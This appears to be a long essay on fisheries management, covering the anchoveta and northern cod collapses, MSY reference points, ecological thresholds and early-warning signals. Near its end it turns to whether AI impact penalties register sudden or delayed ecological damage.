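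In 1972 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific, spread warm water over much of the anchoveta's habitat. Few young fish joined the stock, and the adults crowded into the remaining cool water near the coast, where boats could easily catch them. Peru's catch fell to between 4 and 5 million tonnes in 1972 and to less than 2 million in 1973. Catches took about two decades to return to around 10 million tonnes.

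El Niño and fishing both contributed to the collapse, and their shares are hard to separate. But a rule based on average growth fails in this situation. Caddy, a fisheries scientist at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), pointed out that a quota that looks low under average conditions can greatly exceed what a variable stock can support in a poor period. Managers are reluctant to move far from last year's quota, so they lower it as catches fall, but never by enough to stop the decline.

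Caddy also explained why people overestimate the sustainable catch of a growing fishery. The first boats fish down a stock that has built up over many years. If a fleet starts fishing the unfished example stock at the ideal rate of 0.2, it lands 200,000 tonnes in the first year, 160,000 in the second and 141,000 in the third, and the catch keeps falling toward 100,000. Owners who order boats based on the early catches end up with far too many. Caddy estimated that industrial fisheries took about a decade to grow from half their MSY to the full amount in the 1960s, but only about two years in the 1970s.

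Management was much slower than that. In a herring fishery that Caddy describes, scientists recorded a large decline in 1965 but assumed it had natural causes. The ban on commercial fishing came in 1976, after the collapse.

### How Canada overestimated its cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where Europeans began fishing them around 1481. In the century before 1950, the catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year with no obvious sign of decline, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a panel's report to Canada's fisheries minister. Large trawlers then arrived that could reach the cod as they gathered offshore to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign fleets, and fell to 140,000 tonnes by 1978.

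Three scientists at the fisheries department, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, describe what managers tried next. From 1973 to 1976 they based quotas on the fishing rate that gives the maximum yield. These quotas were so high that the fleets could not fill them, even at a fishing mortality close to 1.0. (Fishing mortality, also written F, is here a continuous rate. On its own, a rate of 1.0 kills 63 percent of the fish in a year, and a rate of 0.2 kills 18 percent.)

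In 1977, 15 years before the northern cod collapse, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and, on paper, replaced the goal of maximum yield with a more cautious target, F₀.₁. This is the fishing rate at which a small increase in fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as the same increase would in an unfished stock. For northern cod it was 0.20, and until 1983 scientists advised an even lower rate, 0.16, to let the stock rebuild.

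This caution failed because of how scientists estimated the stock. They reconstructed it from the ages of the fish that boats had landed, which gave them little information about the fish still alive. To estimate those, they could use either the catch rates of commercial trawlers or the department's own research survey. The survey always gave the lower estimate. The scientists had no good reason to trust one measure more than the other, so they usually chose a number about halfway between the two.

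The catch rates were misleading. They more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but Baird and colleagues later concluded that part of the increase came from crews getting better at catching fish. Cod also gather in dense groups, so a well-equipped trawler can still fill its net when few groups are left.

The survey also had problems. It found few cod in 1984 and 1985, but those years had the coldest bottom water in the series, and the survey also found fewer of the flatfish that boats hardly fished. The scientists suspected that the cold had kept fish away from the nets. In 1986 the survey count jumped, and the two measures nearly agreed. The 1987 assessment estimated the stock at 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over, and fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly on target.

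Two more years of data and a more objective method showed that the 1986 count had been a fluke and that the stock that year had been only about 60 percent of the estimate. Harris found that fishing mortality had been at least twice the target since 1977, and that the stock had grown until 1984 only because unusually many young fish had joined it. Inshore fishermen had doubted the official account of the stock for years, and the panel thought scientists might have listened to them if the scientists had been less committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

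If managers of the example stock aim for F = 0.2 but overestimate its size by two-thirds, they actually fish at 0.33. The stock settles at 167,000 tonnes and yields 56,000, a little over half the MSY. If they believe the stock is twice its true size, they fish at 0.4, which equals r, and the stock dies out. An AI that followed the same rule with the same estimates would have set nearly the same quotas.

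Political decisions then made the error worse. The corrected estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set the quota at 235,000, which scientists expected to hold the stock steady. The fleets landed about 250,000. In February 1990 the Harris panel put fishing mortality at 0.45 or more and urged an immediate cut to 0.30, then to 0.20 as soon as feasible, but it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. Canada closed the fishery in 1992. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

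### The dispute over what killed the cod

Fisheries scientists still disagree about the last years of the collapse. Surveys and the ages of the catch show roughly how many cod disappear each year. Landings explain some of the losses, and the assessment model counts most of the rest as natural mortality (M), which covers hunger, cold, disease and predators. If crews threw dead fish overboard or landed them without reporting them, the model can count those deaths as natural too.

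Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the cod's natural mortality rate, which excludes deaths from fishing, rose from below 0.4 to 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. A rate of 2.5 would by itself kill 92 percent of the fish in a year. The assessment links high natural mortality to a shortage of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Capelin collapsed in 1991, when the sea was extremely cold.

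George Rose and Carl Walters ran the department's data through a different model and gave overfishing a much larger role. Their 2019 paper, summarized in The Independent's *How Many Fish Are in the Sea?*, cites unreported catches by foreign fleets and small fish that Canadian boats discarded. Jeffrey Hutchings, Rose and Peter Shelton also argued in 2019 that such a pattern of natural deaths would be unprecedented for a fish with a life history like cod's.

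In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), reviewers accepted that fishing may have caused some of the cod deaths counted as natural. But they found that the largest rise in deaths predicted from capelin came in 1992, just after the capelin collapsed.

The two explanations are compatible. When more fish die of hunger, the stock has less growth to spare, so a quota that was already too high exceeds the sustainable catch by even more. The dispute still affects quotas. Someone who blames nature for the collapse will expect little benefit from catching less, and Rose and Walters think this belief led the department to raise quotas too readily.

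### How northern cod became "healthy"

The moratorium on cod fishing lasted 32 years, though many people had expected the cod to return within a few. Small inshore fisheries continued for most of that time. The spawning stock (the biomass of mature fish) reached its lowest point in 1995 and grew mainly between 2010 and 2016. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. On 12 June 2026 it announced that the stock was in the healthy zone and raised the quota by about 55 percent, from 38,000 tonnes to just under 60,000, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).

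Canada's fisheries department sorts stocks into three zones using two reference points, which are stock sizes that trigger a change in management. A stock is in the critical zone below the limit reference point, in the cautious zone between the two points, and in the healthy zone above the upper stock reference. A stock can therefore change zones because the number of fish changes or because the department moves a reference point, and both happened with northern cod.

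Until 2023, Fisheries and Oceans Canada considered the cod stock to be in the critical zone if it fell below the average spawning stock of the 1980s. The department then replaced that limit with 40 percent of the stock size that produces maximum sustainable yield. Under the old model and limit, the spawning stock in 2021 was 0.52 times the limit. Under the new ones, the 2021 stock was 1.16 times the limit, which put it outside the critical zone, even though the estimate of its size fell from 411,000 to 368,000 tonnes. The department attributes the change to the lower limit and not to more cod.

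The limit has kept falling since, as shown in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). In the table, the limit in tonnes is the spawning stock divided by the ratio of that stock to the limit.

| Assessment | Year estimated | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Multiple of the limit | Limit (tonnes) |
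|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2021 | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| 2023 review | 2021 | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 |
| 2026 | 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

From the first row to the last, the multiple rose by a factor of 4.4. The estimated stock grew by a factor of 1.3, and the limit shrank by a factor of 3.3. Against the old limit, the 2026 stock would stand at 0.69 and still be in the critical zone. (The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40 percent higher than the new one, but the figures from the 2023 review make it two and a half times as high.)

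A limit based on MSY falls when conditions get worse. In the logistic model, if food becomes scarce and K drops from 1,000,000 to 500,000 tonnes, the stock that produces MSY drops from 500,000 to 250,000 tonnes. A stock of 250,000 tonnes then goes from half the ideal size to the ideal size without growing. Similarly, the department's scientists warned in 2024 that higher natural mortality lowers the limit for cod, so the same biomass gets a better rating. In 2026 they wrote that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports.

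One of them had advised against the new limit. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025) showed that the stock size for MSY changes by about 1 million tonnes depending on which years go into the averages. Across models with different assumptions about natural mortality, the limit based on MSY varied by about 260,000 tonnes, while a limit based on the number of young fish varied by 48,000. The 2023 review preferred MSY because it accounts for growth and survival as well as the number of young produced. That is an advantage, and the old limit was also open to question. But a limit is supposed to mark serious harm, and the MSY-based limit depends heavily on the choice of years.

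Whether the cod have increased in the last few years also depends on the model. In the 2026 assessment, the spawning stock nearly doubled from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026. In 2025, Fisheries and Oceans Canada had put the 2022 stock at 541,000 tonnes and found no growth since. The two assessments differ mainly in how they use tagging data. Fishers have returned fewer tags than scientists expected from the size of the catch, and nobody yet knows why. The 2026 assessment leaves out all tagging data since 2020, which made the estimates more stable.

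The boundary of the healthy zone is also new, as the department had not defined one for this stock in the 2025 assessment. It is 80 percent of the stock size for MSY, or about 475,000 tonnes, which is twice the limit. The same boundary would have put the stock just inside the healthy zone on the 2025 figures.

There are signs of improvement. In 2024 and 2025 capelin were close to their highest level since the collapse, and natural mortality among cod has declined. There is also far less fishing than in the 1980s. Fishing mortality was about 0.04 in 2025, so even if the stock is only half as large as the department estimates, a 55 percent increase would leave fishing mortality well below 0.20.

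Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if boats and anglers together take about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 36 percent at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had urged the government to stay at the 2025 level until the stock had grown for longer. In Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), the fishery scientist Rebecca Schijns notes that a stock of this size counted as critically depleted a few years ago.

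### The cod next door

Another cod stock, which managers call 3Ps after its fishing area, lives off the south coast of Newfoundland. Canada closed the directed fishery in 1993, and the stock grew during the closure. After the fishery reopened in 1997, fishing mortality reached 0.3 within two years, and the stock began to shrink again. It has been in the critical zone since 2000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 26,700 tonnes, 40 percent of the limit.

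Fishing alone no longer explains why the 3Ps cod stock is so low. Fishing mortality has been between 0.02 and 0.04 since 2020. The water has warmed, the cod are short of food, and those aged six and over weigh on average 57 percent less than in the mid-1980s. Silver hake, which prefer warmer water, have replaced cod as the most abundant fish of their kind in the survey. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department told reporters the stock was at some of its lowest levels in history and showed no sign of recovery, although the main data on the spawning stock were missing for that year.

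Scientists set the limit for 3Ps cod at 66,000 tonnes, the stock size below which they had seen only low numbers of young fish. Because the limit is based on those observations rather than on MSY, it doesn't fall automatically when the water warms or the cod grow more slowly.

### Is MSY to blame?

In *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), the Canadian fisheries scientist Peter Larkin argued that fishing at the maximum puts populations at too much risk. A quota for a whole stock can wipe out its less productive parts. Fishing also removes the older age groups, which leaves the stock dependent on each year's young. Species eat and compete with one another, so a fleet cannot take the maximum from all of them at once. The largest catch is also not the most profitable one, because the last few tonnes take a lot of extra fishing.

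Pauly and Froese think the epitaph for maximum sustainable yield (MSY) was premature and blame the way people used the concept. Some scientists replaced Schaefer's curve with more flexible ones that lacked a firm biological basis. With one choice of settings, the stock size that gives the highest sustainable catch drops from half the unfished size (K) to about 12 percent of it, so a badly depleted stock looks fine. Agencies in several major countries came to aim for 30 to 40 percent of K. For orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that gathers around underwater mountains, managers added up separate populations and calculated a single MSY for all of them, although a large population on one mountain does not replace fish caught on another. Many of these populations collapsed.

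The defenders of MSY also accept much of the criticism. Pauly and Froese want it to be a limit, not a target. A manager who achieves the MSY stock size on average will still be below it half the time. They recommend keeping stocks at around 60 percent of K, and higher for the small fish that seabirds and larger fish eat. In the logistic model, the example stock kept at 600,000 tonnes still yields 96,000 tonnes a year, 96 percent of the maximum, with a fishing rate 20 percent lower. A designer who told an AI to maximize the yield would give up the larger stock for the last 4 percent of the catch.

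The collapse of northern cod supports neither side completely. After 1977 its managers aimed for less than the maximum, as the defenders of MSY recommend, but the stock collapsed because they overestimated its size. A 20 percent margin in the fishing rate doesn't protect against an estimate that is two-thirds too high. Larkin's objections about species and places also remain, since no single-species target accounts for the capelin that cod need. Pauly and Froese concede that nobody can take the MSY of every stock at once, and that K has changed radically for many stocks.

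The evidence from fisheries worldwide is more favorable to management than these collapses suggest. In a 2025 review, FAO classed 64.5 percent of marine stocks as fished within sustainable levels and 35.5 percent as overfished, judging each against the stock size that produces MSY. Weighted by catch, the sustainable share was 77 percent, because large stocks tend to be in better condition. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that stocks supplying about half of the world's reported marine catch were, on average, increasing. Most of these stocks have regular scientific assessments and enforced catch limits. In regions with less developed management, fishing rates were on average three times as high and stocks half as abundant.

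## Do ecosystems have thresholds, and can they be seen in advance?

In Schaefer's logistic model, a stock recovers whenever fishing stops, however small it has become. Some real populations have not recovered. Before 1930, fleets on North America's Great Lakes fished heavily for herring in Lake Erie and whitefish in Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) reports that neither population showed any sign of returning to its old numbers after fishing eased. Pollution doesn't explain the herring's decline, which happened in the early 1920s, before the worst damage to the lake.

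Holling, a Canadian ecologist, suggested that fishing had pushed these populations out of one "domain of attraction" and into another. A domain of attraction is the set of conditions from which a system settles toward a particular state. A population recovers from a small loss because it is still inside its domain. If a larger loss pushes it across the boundary, it moves toward a different state even if fishing stops.

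This led him to separate two properties that people often confuse. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a faster return meaning greater stability. He defined resilience as the amount of disturbance a system can absorb while the relationships among its parts persist.

The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests, shows that a system can be very resilient but not very stable. The budworm had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and 1973 and was extremely rare in between. Each outbreak killed most of the mature balsam fir, which gave spruce and birch room to grow, and then young fir grew back. The populations swing wildly, but budworm, fir, spruce and birch all persist because of those swings.

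Lake Michigan's trout looked much steadier. The yearly catch fluctuated around six million pounds (2,700 tonnes) from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and fell to almost nothing by the 1950s. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after the Welland Canal was built, probably triggered the collapse. Lampreys were still very scarce at the time, so Holling argued that decades of fishing had already used up the trout's resilience, and that if the lamprey hadn't come, some other surprise would have had the same effect. He thought a responsible effort to take the maximum sustained yield could conceivably raise the chance of extinction.

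### A harvested stock with two stable states

In 1977 Robert May showed how two stable states can arise in very simple models. One of them describes a resource that grows logistically while something consumes it. With the settings that Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) used in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, and leaving out random shocks, it is

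dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c · x²/(1 + x²)

where x is the biomass and c is the harvesting pressure. The first term is Schaefer's growth curve with r = 1 and K = 10. The second is the harvest. When x is large, the fraction x²/(1 + x²) is close to 1, so the harvest is nearly c whatever the size of the stock, much like a fixed quota. When x is small, the harvest falls off steeply. *Monitoring resilience in bursts* explains this shape for grazing animals, which eat as fast as they can digest when plants are plentiful and only what they can find when plants are scarce.

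The biomass stays constant when growth equals harvest. Apart from x = 0, this happens where

c = (1 − x/10)(1 + x²)/x

At c = 2.0, three values of x satisfy the equation: 7.32, 2.00 and 0.68. The highest and lowest are stable. The stock moves toward 7.32 from any biomass above 2.00, and toward 0.68 from any below it. The middle value, the tipping biomass, is therefore the boundary between Holling's two domains.

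| Pressure c | Stable biomass | Tipping biomass | Loss needed to tip the stock | Return time | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | 5.32 | 2.1 | 1.96 |
| 2.3 | 6.59 | 2.89 | 3.70 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | 2.15 | 5.2 | 2.43 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 0.44 | 26.0 | 2.50 |

As c rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the stable biomass declines smoothly from 7.3 to 5.0, the catch keeps improving, and the tipping biomass climbs. At the threshold, c ≈ 2.604, the stable and tipping biomasses meet at 4.78 and both disappear, leaving about 0.44 as the only stable biomass. Raising c from 2.60 to 2.61, an increase of 0.4 percent, therefore reduces the stock's biomass by 91 percent. This is a problem for any impact penalty that scores an action by the changes seen so far.

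Lowering c back to 2.60 doesn't restore the stock, because a biomass of 0.44 is also stable at that pressure. The stock stays low until c falls below about 1.79, 31 percent under the threshold, and then climbs to about 7.7. This is called hysteresis, and it means that at any pressure between 1.79 and 2.604, the state of the stock depends on its history as well as on the present harvest.

The fourth column of the table shows resilience in Holling's sense. At c = 2.0, the stock can lose almost three-quarters of its biomass at once and recover, but at c = 2.6, a 9 percent loss is enough to tip it.

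The stock's MSY, discussed in the last section, is rK/4, or 2.5. The catch column reaches exactly that at c = 2.6, less than 0.2 percent below the threshold. An AI that searched this model for the largest steady catch would settle at that point. At c = 2.5, it would catch 97 percent as much, and the stock could survive a loss five times as large as it could at c = 2.6.

The threshold in this model comes from the way people harvest as well as from the fish. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) compares the model with a version in which the harvest is proportional to abundance, as it is under a fixed fishing rate. In that version, the stock shrinks gradually to zero as the fishing rate rises and recovers along the same path as the rate falls.

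### Slowing down as a warning

The return time in the table is the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 percent of its original size. It equals 1/|λ|, where λ is the slope of dx/dt at the stable biomass:

λ = 1 − x/5 − 2cx/(1 + x²)²

At c = 2.6 and x = 5, this gives 1 − 1 − 26/676, or −0.038, and a return time of 26. The unit of time is 1/r, which is two and a half years for a stock with r = 0.4 a year, as in the last section's example. For that stock, the return time grows from about 5 years at c = 2.0 to 65 years at c = 2.6.

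This is because growth and harvest almost cancel over a wider range of biomass as c rises. If the stock loses 0.1 units at c = 2.0, growth exceeds harvest by 0.046 per unit of time. After the same loss at c = 2.6, the surplus is only 0.003. Ecologists call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

Weather and chance events constantly disturb ecosystems, so recovery can be studied without disturbing one deliberately, which few managers would do. An ecosystem that recovers slowly still retains most of the effect of last month's disturbance when the next one arrives. Successive measurements therefore become more alike, and their correlation, called lag-1 autocorrelation, rises toward 1. The variance also rises because the effects of the disturbances accumulate.

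For small random shocks and measurements one time unit apart, the autocorrelation is e^(−1/T), where T is the return time. In the model, the autocorrelation is 0.62 at c = 2.0, 0.83 at 2.5 and 0.96 at 2.6. If the shocks stay the same size, the standard deviation is about 3.5 times as large at 2.6 as at 2.0. These increases are early-warning signals, and computing them doesn't require knowing the equation or the threshold.

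Dakos and colleagues tested such signals on simulated data from the model, with random shocks and measurement errors added. They raised c from 1 to 2.68 over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. The autocorrelation within a moving window of 485 steps rose almost steadily until the collapse. The trend scored 0.91, where 1 means that every later value is higher than every earlier one. In a second simulation, much larger shocks sometimes threw the stock into the low state and back again. This switching, called flickering, became more frequent as the final shift approached.

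Few fisheries could supply that much data, because a window of 485 yearly surveys would take 485 years to fill. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review of the field, puts the minimum at about 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, and a manager needs several estimates to see a trend. Canada closed its northern cod fishery only 15 years after taking control of it.

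The signal also comes late, because most of the slowing happens close to the threshold. Raising the pressure from c = 2.0 to 2.5 covers more than four-fifths of the distance to the threshold, but only lengthens the return time from 2.1 to 5.2. Collecting a longer series takes time, and harvesting pressure usually changes in the meantime.

### The experiments at Peter Lake

The best field tests come from Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in northern Michigan. Peter Lake and neighboring Paul Lake were one hourglass-shaped lake until people built an earth dike across the middle, according to *Time scale of resilience loss*. Researchers can change one lake and compare it with the other, which has the same weather.

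*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment to change Peter Lake's food web by adding largemouth bass, a predator. In 2008, small fish that eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult bass. Bass dominated the comparison lake. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by the end of August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass.

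The small fish began to gather in shoals, probably for safety, and their numbers fell. Larger zooplankton took over, and the amount of algae fluctuated. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar levels of zooplankton biomass and chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates how much algae is in the water.

Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes each summer. For each day, Carpenter and colleagues calculated the signals from the daily values of the preceding 28 days. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of the 2009 season and early in the 2010 season. The rate of return from small disturbances was close to zero for most of July 2009, more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The comparison lake showed no sign of an outside shock that could have caused these signals.

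The warning came a year before the shift was complete, but the shift may already have begun. By early July 2009, the team had added 27 of the 42 bass, and the food web was reorganizing. Nobody tried to stop the change, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warning had come early enough to stop it.

The researchers also had nearly every advantage. They changed the lake slowly, knew what was causing the change, monitored the lake constantly, and had a second lake nearby for comparison. Carpenter says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem, but he compares a shift that has begun to a runaway train.

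The next experiment tested whether people could act on a warning. Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, fertilized Peter Lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae. From 1 June 2015, they added nitrogen and phosphorus every day, including 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake. They planned to stop fertilizing when the warning signals exceeded limits set in advance. They left Paul Lake alone and fertilized a third lake throughout.

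When the signals crossed the limits, the team stopped fertilizing Peter Lake. Algae growth there quickly declined, and conditions came to resemble those in the unfertilized lake, while the third lake developed a large bloom, according to the University of Virginia. Michael Pace, who led the study, said the warnings had come more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is good evidence that an alarm rule can work in a real lake, but weaker evidence that the lake had a threshold, because algae deprived of fertilizer would be expected to grow less whether or not a sudden shift lay ahead. By the stricter test in Beisner (2003), an ecosystem has moved to an alternative stable state only if it stays there after the manipulation ends. Pace's team stopped adding fertilizer early, so the experiment did not test this in Peter Lake.

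Two weeks was also enough only because the team could cut off the nutrients at once. Farmland around a lake may keep leaking phosphorus for years. A fishery can in principle close overnight, but in the herring fishery that Caddy described, the ban came 11 years after the recorded decline. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace says it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start than to rely on warnings.

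Measuring many places at once can sometimes replace measuring one place over a long time, because slow recovery also makes neighboring places more alike. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues fertilized a lake to induce a bloom. Spatial signals rose before the bloom but did not discernibly change in an unfertilized lake.

### Shifts without a warning, and warnings without a shift

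Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in 2010 that ecosystems can shift without warning. The theory of slowing down assumes that a system stays near an equilibrium and returns to it after each small push. In many ecological models, populations instead cycle or fluctuate chaotically, and Hastings and Wysham found sudden shifts in such models without a prior rise in variance.

A system with an equilibrium can also leave it without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. In the harvesting model at c = 2.0, a disease that kills three-quarters of the stock tips it into the low state, even though its return time the day before was 2.1, unchanged from earlier. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that the standard signals don't reliably warn of shifts caused by single large shocks, accumulated random disturbances or rapid change in the pressure on the system.

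An ecosystem may tolerate any fixed level of pressure within a range and still collapse if the pressure moves through that range faster than the ecosystem can adjust. Even a change that seems slow can be too fast. *Rate-induced tipping in a coral reef ecosystem* (2026) describes a model reef that collapses under a slow increase in fishing effort. Some simulated reefs oscillate first, which might alert an observer, but those that start near the state in which the species coexist typically collapse without oscillating. A system that sets catch limits therefore needs to check how much the limit changes each year, as well as whether each new limit is safe.

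The signals can also rise when no shift is coming. If the weather becomes more variable, so does the fish stock, however resilient it is. Replacing a sensor with a noisier one makes the measurements more variable too. Slowing down occurs before gradual changes as well as sudden ones. In Schaefer's model, the recovery rate falls to zero as the fishing rate approaches r, although the stock declines smoothly. A warning would still be useful there, because the stock is heading for extinction, but it would not show whether a sudden collapse was near.

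Even the direction of the signal is uncertain. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that in some models of populations that breed poorly at low numbers, the domain of attraction narrows and its sides become steeper as the threshold approaches, so recovery speeds up, and variance and autocorrelation fall. A manager who watches only for rising values would read this as good news. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend using the signals, alongside knowledge of how the particular ecosystem works, as evidence about changing resilience rather than as a forecast of when the ecosystem will collapse.

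### Machine-learned warnings and ecological memory

Machine learning lets researchers avoid relying on a single statistic. They simulate thousands of systems, some of which tip, and train a neural network to predict from earlier data which ones will. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say such networks detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. But very few shifts in real ecosystems are documented well enough to train on, so researchers train the networks mostly on simulations from models like the one above. The networks may therefore miss a shift that works differently from the training examples.

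*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tests signals learned from data against both gradual and rate-induced shifts. One test uses May's harvesting model with biomass measured as a share of carrying capacity (K), which puts the threshold at 0.26 instead of 2.6. In one rate-induced case, pressure rises in the same pattern in every run, but half as fast in the runs that don't tip. A useful signal has to detect that difference before the outcome is visible. These tests use simulations with known equations and clean labels, which aren't available for real lakes.

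*Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities of species that benefit one another. In the model, crowding takes effect only after a delay, and longer delays make the populations oscillate. A network trained on communities with delays of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25 correctly predicted the fluctuations at 0.28, outside its training range. A manager would need this kind of extrapolation, but the network predicted the onset of oscillations rather than a collapse.

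The delay is one form of ecological memory, the influence of past conditions on present change. A tree's growth this year, for example, depends partly on the weather in earlier years. The harvesting model has no memory, because its next step depends only on the current x and c.

Slow recovery is a less reliable sign of danger in systems with memory. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (Khalighi, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 simple models, each with two stable states, with and without memory. Memory slowed recovery, but a temporary stress generally had to be stronger or longer to tip the system. The paper uses "resilience" for the speed of recovery and "resistance" for the strength of stress needed to tip the system, so memory tended to increase resilience as Holling defined it. A manager who saw such a system recover slowly could wrongly conclude that it was fragile.

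Memory can also make a system look safer than it is. In the simulations, some systems collapsed well after the pressure had returned to its old level. A fishery with this property could pass every check in the year its managers cut the quota and still collapse later. Khalighi and colleagues also fitted a model without memory to data from a system that had it. The fitted model reproduced the data well but put the thresholds in the wrong places. These results come from very small models, and how strong memory is in any given fish stock is still an open question.

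### How common are thresholds?

This would matter less if ecological thresholds were rare. Walker and Meyers (2004) started a database of them because researchers had little evidence to work with.

In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities. If thresholds were common and easy to see, the effects should jump beyond some level of pressure, but the team rarely found such a jump. Mostly, the effects grew larger and more varied as the pressure increased.

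This result is evidence against basing policy on a supposed safe limit below which pressure does no harm. It is weaker evidence about whether thresholds exist, because when Hillebrand's team ran the analysis on artificial data that contained thresholds, modest variation between cases was enough to hide them. For example, if 50 lakes each have a sharp threshold at a different nutrient level, their average response is a smooth slope.

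Shallow lakes are the textbook example of an ecosystem with two stable states, one with clear water and rooted plants and the other murky with algae. If they do have two states, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into a clear group and a murky group. In 2023 Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined long-term chlorophyll records from shallow lakes and found that two separate states did not help explain them. This is a more direct challenge to the theory than Hillebrand's, because shallow lakes are where it was supposed to work best.

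Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), who defend the theory, had already conceded that field observations can only hint at alternative stable states and that a good diagnosis also needs experiments and models. A survey of many lakes can show that having two stable states is not the general pattern, but it can't rule them out in a particular lake.

Some of the older cases come close to passing Beisner's test. An experimental fishery that began in 1939 greatly reduced the perch in Windermere, an English lake. Nobody had removed perch from the lake's North Basin since 1947, but Holling reported in 1973 that they had shown no tendency to recover. A 17-year experiment in the dry rangelands of the western United States found that grass does not return when the cattle leave if trees and shrubs have grown dense enough to take most of the water. Holling admitted that his examples were a biased sample and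 that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered completely. A population can also stay low without a second stable state if its surroundings have changed, as they have for the 3Ps cod, whose water has warmed.

The evidence supports the existence of thresholds in some ecosystems, but not the assumption that every ecosystem has one. This makes it hard for a manager to decide about a single ecosystem, because data collected before a threshold is crossed may show no sign of it.

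In *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014) simulated a fish population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They recorded the population's size for 40 time periods while it was still well above that threshold. They fitted three models to the record, one without a threshold and two with one, and all three matched it closely. The model without a threshold scored best on two of the three standard criteria for choosing among models, because it was simpler and explained the data just as well. The harvest plan calculated from that model wiped out the simulated population.

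The models differed only at stock sizes that nobody had observed, so better statistics of the same kind would not have helped. Boettiger and colleagues instead tried a Gaussian process, a method that keeps a range of growth curves that fit the data. The range widens at stock sizes far from any observation. A harvest plan based on this method avoided small stock sizes because a collapse there could not be ruled out. Across simulations with 96 different settings, the plan did nearly as well as one based on the true model, even though the data included no observations of the threshold. The test was easy, with a single species and no errors in measuring the stock, but the standard approach still failed.

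## Does an impact penalty register damage that is sudden or delayed?

An impact penalty can only penalize an agent for changes included in the penalty calculation. Near a threshold, an action that will destroy a stock can at first look just like one that does almost no harm. The harvesting model from the last section shows how large the problem is, because its equation gives the outcome of every action.

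The figures below are an original calculation from that equation, without random shocks. An AI sets the harvesting pressure c, and doing nothing means leaving c unchanged. The deviation is the difference between the stock's biomass with the AI's change and without it.

### The same step at two pressures

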